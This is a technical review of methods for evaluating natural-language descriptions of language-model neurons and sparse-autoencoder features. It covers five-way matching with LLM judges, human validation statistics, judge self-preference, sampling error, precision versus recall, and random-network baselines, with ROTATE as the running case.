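Calderon and colleagues found large differences of this kind within single datasets. When models rated images of skin lesions, all of them passed for colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When models rated summaries of news articles, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

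They recommend testing each domain separately and applying the correction to all the p-values together. For ROTATE and the two sets of SAE descriptions, three annotators would give nine p-values. Each method would need its own sample of questions, so with 100 per method, each annotator would answer 300.

That is a lot of work for three people, but a newer test lets a larger group share the questions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses whole panels of answers and doesn't require knowing who gave each one. Every question needs at least three human answers, but they can come from different people for each question.

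The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In five-way matching with the options in random order, chance agreement is 20%. If two people agree on 68% of questions, alpha is about (0.68 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.6.

A program repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, with replacement, and picks three human answers for each. It calculates alpha for these answers, replaces one answer per question with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples. By default, the margin allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to rise by 10%. If the human alpha is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so the margin is 0.04.

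Omar and colleagues compared the two tests in simulations where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. At the same rate of false passes, their test accepted more of the better models. It accepted 88% of them with 100 questions and 98% with 200, while accepting fewer than 5% of the worse models.

They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. For five-way matching, an alpha of 0.2 means people agree on about 36% of the questions. Avrahamy and colleagues don't report how often their students agreed, but both simple models above predict a rate higher than 36%.

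Five-way matching also has an advantage over most of the tasks these tests were made for, because every question has a target and the researcher can compare the judge's accuracy directly with people's. Omar and colleagues could do this for one of their 20 datasets, a set of small images with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. A five-way target is less certain than a photograph's label, since a distractor may fit too, but comparing accuracy would still show whether the judge or the students were better at finding it.

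Human answers can also help correct the score. Suppose that on 300 random questions people choose the target 60% of the time and the judge 56%. If the judge scores 55% on the full set, adding the 4-point difference gives an estimate of 59% for human readers. The correction has a standard error of about 2.6 points if only one of them chooses the target on 20% of the questions, and 1.3 points if this happens on 5%. It is therefore most useful when the judge succeeds and fails on much the same questions as people.

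### Checking one judge against another

A second model is a cheaper check than a group of people. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both to check a detection test in *C²R*, which compares ways to train sparse autoencoders. They sampled 128 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from 15 texts, and GPT-5-mini predicted whether the feature would activate on 15 others.

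GPT-5-mini matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate could look much better than the correlation because one answer was much more common than the other. Suppose a feature activates on few of the texts, so that people and the judge each answer yes 5.5% of the time. A match rate of 97.3% would then give a correlation of only 0.74, and a program that always answered no would match the people 94.5% of the time. Five-way matching avoids this problem if the options are in random order, because a judge that always answered 2 would match a person only about 20% of the time.

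Jin and colleagues then scored all the descriptions again with GPT-5. Within each training method, GPT-5's scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with the smaller model's. This is good evidence that the two models mostly agreed about which features had good descriptions, but weaker evidence that the choice of judge doesn't affect comparisons between methods. A correlation stays the same if one judge lowers every score by the same amount, and GPT-5 could have lowered the scores for one method more than for another. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare the average scores and the differences between methods under both judges.

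GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. A judge from a different company would give a better second opinion on the ROTATE questions. A few thousand questions would be enough to see whether ROTATE keeps its lead.

### When related models write and judge

Models that judge text sometimes favour their own writing or that of a related model, which researchers call self-preference. The judge in the five-way test was a Gemini model, and a Gemini model may well have written the channel descriptions too, since Avrahamy and colleagues used Gemini-2.0-Flash to write whole-neuron descriptions and to generate test sentences from channel descriptions.

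A judge's preference for Gemini's style could affect the score if the methods shared a pool of distractors, because a target in Gemini's style might then appear alongside distractors in GPT-4's. Drawing each method's distractors from its own descriptions avoids this, since the preference can't help the judge find the target when a Gemini model wrote all five descriptions.

A judge related to the writer could still have an advantage understanding the descriptions. Suppose the writer describes a channel as "contexts of deferral", and both the writer and the judge associate that phrase with "until" and "wasn't". A human reader might not make that connection. The judge would then score higher than people even if the same writer wrote every distractor, and shuffling the options wouldn't remove this advantage.

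The scores for SAE features show no sign of a strong family preference, since GPT-4's descriptions from Neuronpedia scored higher than the other set. But the two sets were based on different evidence, so GPT-4's descriptions may have been better.

Self-preference is a greater risk in the head-to-head test, where the two descriptions can come from different model families. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, ROTATE's whole-neuron descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with MaxAct++, a set from another research group. A preference for Gemini's style in the Gemini judge could have contributed to these wins, but it could not explain ROTATE's wins over the other baseline, whose descriptions Gemini-2.0-Flash also wrote. The human validation also suggests that the judge had no strong preference for Gemini's writing. Such a preference would have made it disagree more often with the students,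 who didn't know which method had produced each description.

To measure self-preference, a researcher needs to test two writers and two judges in every combination. Having two models swap roles isn't enough, because the swap changes the writer and the judge at the same time, and neither model judges its own descriptions.

A complete experiment on five-way matching might give results like these, which are invented:

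| Writer | Gemini judge | Other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% | 52% |
| Other model | 55% | 53% |

The Gemini judge scores 8 points higher than the other judge on Gemini's descriptions, but only 2 points higher on the other model's. The 2 points could mean that Gemini is a slightly better judge in general. The remaining 6 points come from the pairing of writers and judges. This comparison requires both writers to describe the same channels from the same evidence, because differences in difficulty could otherwise produce the same pattern.

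If a Gemini model wrote the channel descriptions, human answers would help interpret such a result. If people also found Gemini's descriptions clearer by about 6 points, the Gemini judge would be closer to a human reader than the other judge was.

### Repeat runs and retired judges

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each token partly at random. Most of this variation averages out over thousands of questions. If 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, the score on 10,000 questions varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.1/(2 × 10,000)), or 0.2 percentage points. On 50 questions, the standard deviation is 3.2 points. Repeat runs therefore matter much more for a validation sample than for the main test.

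Changing the prompt can have a larger effect that doesn't average out. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models with up to five kinds of prompt. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, in 83 with a majority vote over several prompts, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt for each dataset. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested. A researcher who adds a "none of these" option or removes the marked token needs to validate the judge again.

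Replacing the model has the same consequence. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite runs on Google's servers, and other researchers can't keep a copy of it. In a paper later the same year, Omar and colleagues used Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite. Jin and colleagues say that their reliance on GPT-5-mini limits reproducibility.

Saving the questions, the order of the options and the judge's raw replies lets others check the original score after the judge model is no longer available, but they can't use that judge to score new descriptions. To compare new scores with old ones, researchers need to run the old and new judges on the same questions while both are available, then compare the scores for each method. If the new judge scores ROTATE 4 points higher and SAE features 1 point higher, no single adjustment can make the old and new results comparable.

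An open model avoids the problem because anyone can store its weights, and it needn't be much worse. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed on 8 of 17 datasets, as many as GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite did better, passing on 14 of 20. A researcher could use the hosted model for the main score and also report an open judge's score for later comparisons.

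### The sampling error of the score

ROTATE's five-way scores come from 100 random neurons per layer, with 100 questions per neuron. The published table has no error bars. If all 10,000 questions for a layer were independent, a score of 55% would have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points.

But questions about the same neuron are not independent, as in the test of TopK-Iter, because some neurons are easier than others. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions about the same neuron, and each of N neurons has m questions, the standard error is

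√( p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (Nm) )

where p is the accuracy. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor 1 + 99 × 0.1 is 10.9, which raises the standard error from 0.5 to 1.6 points. The 10,000 questions are then worth only about 920 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 may sound small, but it means that the neurons' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 16 points.

The table gives the standard error in percentage points for a score of 55%.

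| Neurons and questions | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, 100 questions each | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 neurons, 1,000 questions each | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 neurons, 10 questions each | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Asking ten times as many questions about the same neurons barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 10,000 questions over 1,000 neurons more than halves it when ρ is 0.1, without any more judge calls. However, the researcher would have to find and describe channels for ten times as many neurons.

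Researchers can calculate the error from the results without assuming a value for ρ. The simplest way is to treat each neuron's accuracy as one observation. If the accuracies of 100 neurons have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error of their average is 16/√100 = 1.6 points.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. A program draws 100 neurons at random, with replacement, from the original 100. It keeps all the questions for each neuron it draws, calculates the overall accuracy, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling single questions instead would give roughly the naive error of 0.5 points.

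A comparison of two methods should use the same neurons and texts for both. The researcher subtracts one method's accuracy from the other's for each neuron and averages the differences. This removes much of the variation due to neurons that are hard for any method, for instance because their top-activating inputs have little in common. If each method has a standard error of 1.6 points and their accuracies are uncorrelated across neurons, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points. It falls to 1.6 points if the correlation is 0.5 and to 1.0 if it is 0.8.

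ROTATE beat the better set of SAE descriptions by 8 to 13 points in the four layers tested. Even without pairing, the smallest lead is more than three standard errors if ρ is 0.1, and about two if ρ is 0.3, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which neurons were chosen. Smaller differences are less certain. In layer 22 of Llama, the two sets of SAE descriptions scored 41% and 40%, which is effectively a tie.

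Error bars calculated from a sample of neurons apply only to the layers those neurons came from. Avrahamy and colleagues chose two layers of each model where they expected its vectors to line up well with the vocabulary. ROTATE's five-way scores were lower in the other layers they tried, at 37% to 44% in three layers of Gemma and 36% to 41% in two layers of Llama. These scores differ from the main ones by several times the sampling error, so a score of 55% does not reliably show how well ROTATE's descriptions match neurons across a whole model.

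## What a correct match shows about a description

A correct match can reveal little about a description, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In five-way matching, the judge sees a text on which the neuron fired strongly and picks which of five descriptions fits it best. A correct match is evidence that the target description fits that text better than the other four do. It does not show whether the description also fits texts on which the neuron is silent, or how much the answer depends on this neuron rather than another.

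### Top-activating texts and recall

Avrahamy and colleagues took each neuron's 100 test texts from the 1,000 that activated it most in a two-million-token sample of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The peak activations in those 1,000 texts fall on 0.05% of the sample's tokens. No question includes a text on which the neuron does not activate, so the score would be the same whether the target description fitted all such texts or none of them.

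Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a framework that makes this precise. For one neuron and one description, they make two lists with an entry for every input in a collection. The first list, a, has a 1 wherever the neuron fires strongly, and the second, c, has a 1 wherever the description fits. Almost all published tests of descriptions compare these two lists in some way, and Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 studies into the scheme. A common test shows people only the top-activating inputs and asks them whether the description fits. The resulting score is

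recall = (inputs where a = 1 and c = 1) / (inputs where a = 1)

This formula doesn't use the entries of c for silent inputs. Precision has the same numerator but divides by the number of inputs that the description fits. Intersection over union (IoU) divides by the number of inputs where either list has a 1.

Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

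| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only IoU singles out the right description.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks for scoring methods. Both start from a correct description. The missing labels test changes about half of the 1s in c to 0s, as if the description had become too narrow. The extra labels test adds 1s at random until there are about twice as many, as if it had become too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They ran the checks in eight settings, on neurons and similar units from image and language models, and counted how often each score fell by more than a tiny margin. They also ran them on simulated neurons that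 matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in every test.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

The extra labels here were random, but real categories that were too broad gave nearly identical results. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each score separated right from wrong descriptions for neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Correlation reached 0.88 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

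Mixing some random texts into a test may not repair it. The version of correlation in the last row of the table used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Suppose a description fits one input in a thousand, and a broader version fits two in a thousand. On average, the 25 random inputs will include only 0.025 inputs that fit the broader version alone, so the two versions will nearly always get the same score.

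### "Text about animals" for a neuron that fires on horses

Nobody seems to have run these checks on five-way matching, so the following is inferred from the framework, not measured. Suppose a collection of 10,000 texts has 100 about horses and 900 about other animals, and a neuron fires only on the 100 about horses. On a question about a horse race, the options are "text about animals", "programming and software", "instructions and obedience", "scheduling of future events" and "legal contracts". The judge will pick "text about animals", just as it would have picked "horses" if that had been the option instead.

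The table compares three descriptions of this neuron, assuming that 30 of the horse texts are about racehorses and that each random distractor fits 10% of texts. It uses the earlier formula for distractors that also fit.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Expected matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Text about animals | 100% | 10% | 66% to 82% |
| Racehorses | 30% | 100% | 34% to 82% |

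If the judge chooses evenly among the descriptions that fit, "text about animals" scores the same as "horses", even though nine out of ten texts it fits don't activate the neuron. It scores lower only if the judge prefers a more specific distractor whenever one fits, and even then it scores 66%. The result for "racehorses" depends on how literally the judge reads the description. Given a text about a pony, a strict judge would reject "racehorses" and guess, while a more relaxed judge would choose it because it is closer to the text than "legal contracts".

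Like recall, five-way matching would therefore fail the extra labels test, because the extra labels would all be on texts that never appear in a question. It would pass the missing labels test, because a strict judge's accuracy would fall from 82% to about 48% if a perfect description stopped fitting a random half of the horse texts.

Broad descriptions do lower a method's score when it writes many of them, because they also serve as distractors for other neurons. If all the descriptions in the pool became vaguer, so that each fitted 20% of random texts instead of 5%, the highest possible score would fall from 90% to 67%. But one broad description among many good ones lowers the scores of other neurons rather than its own, so a researcher who sees 90% accuracy for a single neuron can't conclude that its description is specific. Distractors from similar neurons would help, because for texts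 about horses, the judge could choose "farm animals" over "text about animals" but not over "horses".

Descriptions that a model writes from top inputs can have the opposite problem and be too specific. In *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers marked which images each description fitted, and the score was the correlation between their marks and the neuron's activation across the whole range of inputs. Two recent methods that rely on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrated on highly activating images and wrote overly specific descriptions. The best method's average correlation was only about 0.2. The study used vision models, but the same problem should occur with text. If a neuron responds to horses in general but the writer sees five texts about racehorses, the writer has no reason to write "horses", and a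 test on top-activating texts may not reveal the mistake.

To check precision, the researcher has to start from the description and search the collection for texts it fits, then run them through the model and count how many activate the neuron. For "text about animals", about one in ten would.

If the collection is too large to label in full, the researcher can label a selected sample of texts. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used an image model that needs little compute to guess which inputs the description fitted. They sampled mostly inputs for which both this guess and the neuron's activation were far from average, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with far fewer ratings. For text, a small language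 model could supply the guesses.

When few texts fit a description, raters giving yes-or-no labels can wrongly mark far more texts than they correctly mark. The crowd workers got about 13% of their labels wrong. If 100 texts in 100,000 are about horses, raters with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 13,000 others. Five-way matching avoids this problem by forcing a choice, so it is a fairly clean measure of something close to recall. A precision check would complement it, even if that check were noisier.

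### How much the neuron contributes to the match

A dot product first selects the channel that responds most strongly to the text, and the judge then decides whether that channel's description fits. The neuron's weights affect the result only by determining which channels can be selected.

A correct match may have little to do with the neuron. Suppose a researcher replaced the 50 channels that ROTATE found for a neuron with those of an unrelated neuron, and used the dot product to choose the channel that responded most strongly to each text. Because the 50 descriptions cover many subjects, one will sometimes fit by luck. If each fits 1% of texts, at least one will fit 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the dot product always selects a description that fits, and the judge guesses among the five options the rest of the time, the unrelated channels would score about 50%, which is at the lower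 end of ROTATE's range.

These figures are invented, and the dot product won't always find the fitting channel. But the same calculation with 15 channels gives only 30%. In the main comparison, ROTATE supplied 50 channels per neuron while the baselines supplied 15 SAE features, so some of ROTATE's lead could come from having more descriptions to choose from. Repeating the test with ROTATE's first 15 channels would show how much.

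The published random baseline probably doesn't show that ROTATE's matches depend on the right neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues report 20% for random channels of other neurons, which is the expected score for channels drawn without regard to the text. If they had drawn 50 channels and kept the most responsive one, the score would very likely have been above 20%. A score of 20% with that selection step would be much better evidence that the matches depend on the right neuron.

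Their ablation experiment gives some of the missing evidence. They removed a channel v from the neuron's weight vector w by computing w − (w · v)v, then measured how much of the activation remained. Removing the channel that responded most to a text brought the neuron's activation close to zero, while removing another of its channels left it almost unchanged. A borrowed channel would usually have a small dot product with w, so removing it should change little. The experiment supports the link between the channel and the neuron, but it doesn't involve the description. A stricter version of five-way matching could count a match only if removing the target channel also cut the neuron's activation on that text by at least half.

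Even a correct match on the right channel shows only part of what the neuron does. The five-way test uses only channels of w_gate, but the sign of the activation depends on w_in. In neuron 9005, the gate channel "until" responds to time expressions, and the activation on those texts is negative. The negative sign reverses the neuron's output, so it promotes words such as "wasn't", "until" and "wait". A correct match on "until" doesn't show the sign or which words are promoted.

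A wrong answer is ambiguous too. The channel may be hard to describe, or the dot product may have selected a channel that contributed little to the activation. In the second case, the judge may be right to reject an accurate description.

### Texts that the description writer may have seen

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on data that wasn't used to write them. Otherwise, a description can score well by repeating details of a few texts, even if those details have nothing to do with the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to waiting, and three of its five example texts come from airport reviews. The writer might describe it as "waiting at airports", which would easily match those texts if the test reused them.

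In the ROTATE experiments, the examples for the channel descriptions and the texts for the five-way questions came from the same two-million-token collection. Avrahamy and colleagues say that they used a separate subset for their head-to-head comparisons on the Pile, one not used to write the descriptions, but they don't say this about the five-way test. They may have removed the overlap without mentioning it, and their released code may show whether they did.

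The possible damage has a limit. Each description used up to five texts, so a neuron with 50 channels used at most 250. If all of these were among its 1,000 top-activating texts, a quarter of the questions would reuse a text that the writer had seen. The score would then be too high by

share of reused texts × (accuracy on reused texts − accuracy on new texts)

With a quarter of the texts reused and a 30-point difference in accuracy, the inflation is 7.5 points.

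The real inflation is probably much smaller, because a reused text helps mainly when its target is the channel whose description was based on it. Only a few channels may often be targets. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) grouped the themes in neurons' top-activating texts and found about five per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and about two and a half in Gemma-2-2B. Five channels with five texts each would make up 2.5% of the 1,000 texts, and the inflation would be less than 1 point.

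Any overlap would favour ROTATE. The SAE descriptions written by the same procedure used at most 75 texts per neuron, and those from Neuronpedia came from a different one. But to explain ROTATE's smallest lead, 8 points, the reused texts would have to be a quarter of the total and 32 points easier than the rest. Overlap could have added to the lead but is very unlikely to account for all of it.

A long document about horses can supply many of a neuron's top-activating texts, and a description based on one passage may match another because both mention the same stable. Removing exact duplicates would not prevent this. The safest procedure is to divide the collection by document, write descriptions from one half, and take the questions from the other.

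### Testing the descriptions with generated sentences

ROTATE's faithfulness test runs in the opposite direction, from the description to the neuron. Gemini-2.0-Flash reads a channel description and writes 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. The researchers run all 80 through the neuron's model and record the neuron's highest activation in each. The channel passes if the average is significantly higher for the sentences that should activate the neuron, by a one-sided t-test at the 5% level.

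| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Better SAE set | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random channels | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

Random channels passed 17% to 25% of the time, well above the 5% one might expect from the significance level, probably because all 40 activating sentences share a subject. Most neurons respond slightly more to some subjects than to others, and 40 sentences are enough to detect a small difference. If both sets vary equally, the averages need to differ by only 0.37 standard deviations for a channel to pass.

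This makes the test less strict about broad descriptions than it first appears. For "text about animals", Gemini would write 40 sentences about various animals. Suppose the horse neuron has an activation of 1 on sentences about horses and 0 on all others. The description would pass if at least three of the 40 sentences were about horses, or at least six if the activations also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 40 neutral sentences wouldn't make the test harder, because the prompt requires them to be completely unrelated to the description.

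Faithfulness is much better than five-way matching at catching a missing condition. If the neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" is described as "the word stop", Gemini will write sentences like "The bus will stop here". Few of them will activate the neuron, which reveals the omission.

Faithfulness is poor at catching descriptions that are too narrow. Every sentence about racehorses activates the horse neuron, so the description "racehorses" passes easily. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests with generated inputs generally have this bias, because the inputs cover only what the description mentions. The difference between average activations, which the t-test examines, also failed their missing labels test because it fell in only 60% of cases.

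Across five layers of Gemma, ROTATE's faithfulness stayed between 43% and 47%, while its five-way matching accuracy ranged from 37% to 60%. One reason could be that faithfulness weights every channel equally, whereas matching gives more weight to channels that are often the target. If half of a neuron's channels were rarely the target and badly described, its faithfulness would fall, but its matching accuracy might not. Weighting faithfulness by how often each channel is the target would make the two scores easier to compare.

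### Comparing whole-neuron descriptions in pairs

For the head-to-head test, Avrahamy and colleagues merged the channel descriptions into one description of at most 50 words for each sign of the activation. They compared these with two sets of descriptions based on top-activating texts, using 150 random neurons from three layers of Llama. The texts were the top 100 in the Pile, those ranked 100 to 500 in the Pile, and the top 100 in FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

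ROTATE did best on the lower-ranked Pile texts. On the top 100, it was nearly level with the descriptions Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote from activating texts and vocabulary lists. This pattern is plausible if descriptions based on the strongest examples miss what happens at weaker activations. Using FineWeb also tests whether descriptions hold up on different data, which the five-way test does not do.

The judge's instructions make this test even more lenient about breadth. A description should win if at least one of its themes explains the text, and the judge must not penalise it for covering other themes. This is fair to a neuron that responds to several things, but it rewards long lists. Suppose two descriptions list random themes unrelated to the neuron, one with ten themes and the other with two, and each theme fits 5% of texts. The longer list would be the only one that fits for 36% of texts,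 and the shorter one for 6%, so the longer list would win six times as often.

Some of ROTATE's descriptions read like such lists. The one that won on "the Posh Dining Room" also mentions workplace interactions, code overrides, authentication and possibly female names, while the rival description has only seven words. Long lists don't always win, though. For a neuron that fired on "player" in code, ROTATE's description covered data pipelines, financial assets, alphabets and much else, and lost to one about media player software. The baseline written by Gemini also had a 50-word limit, so length is less likely to explain ROTATE's wins against it.

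A simple control would compare ROTATE's description of a different neuron with the baseline's description of the right one. If the wrong description still won 30% of the time, breadth would explain a good part of the published win rates.

The next table summarises which errors each test is likely to catch. It follows from the designs and has not been measured.

| Error | Five-way, random distractors | Faithfulness | Head-to-head |
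|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | Caught | Caught | Caught if the rival is better |
| Too broad ("animals" for horses) | Mostly missed | Caught if few sentences mention horses | Caught only if the rival is more exact |
| Missing condition ("stop" for "don't stop") | Missed | Often caught | Caught only if the rival includes it |
| Too narrow ("racehorses" for horses) | Partly caught | Missed | Partly caught |
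| A theme of the neuron left out | Caught | Missed | Caught if the rival includes it |
| Extra themes that don't activate the neuron | Mostly missed | Partly caught | Missed |

Five-way matching and faithfulness complement each other. A method that returned one excellent channel and omitted the rest of the neuron would score 100% on faithfulness but fail on most five-way texts. A method that left out every condition on context could do well on five-way matching and badly on faithfulness. Five-way matching was designed to find omitted themes, so Avrahamy and colleagues call the result completeness.

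### Networks with random weights

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from larger networks with random weights had fuzzing scores close to those from trained networks, and detection gave similar results. They tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and judge the descriptions.

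Heap and colleagues created the random networks in three ways. They used the model before training, replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, or did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. If a feature of a random network fires only on "until", "the word until" is a correct description of it. They therefore recommend random networks as a routine baseline and treat high average scores as insufficient evidence of learned computation.

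No one seems to have tried this with five-way matching. ROTATE's random baseline is no substitute, because its channels come from trained neurons. ROTATE rotates a neuron's weight vector in search of directions with high kurtosis, in which a few vocabulary tokens stand out strongly from the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues showed that training shapes this structure. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the kurtosis of neurons' output weights was near zero at the start and rose sharply early in training. But they measured the weights before ROTATE's rotation, and a search for high kurtosis may find some in random weights too.

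A random neuron could well score far above 20%, most easily if the trained embeddings were kept. Directions that pick out "ride", "riding" and "rides" exist in the embeddings whatever the neuron's weights are. ROTATE penalises channels that move far from the original weight vector, but it might still find several such directions for a random neuron. The dot product would then select the channel closest to the marked token, and the judge could match the channel's description to the example by their shared words.

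A useful experiment would run the entire procedure, including channel search and description writing, on 100 neurons from a trained layer and 100 from each kind of random network. If the trained neurons scored 55% and the neurons from random networks with trained embeddings scored 45%, most of the margin over chance would come from the embeddings and the selection of channels. If the latter group scored 22% instead, those factors would account for little of the margin, and five-way matching would have passed a check on which fuzzing and detection did poorly.
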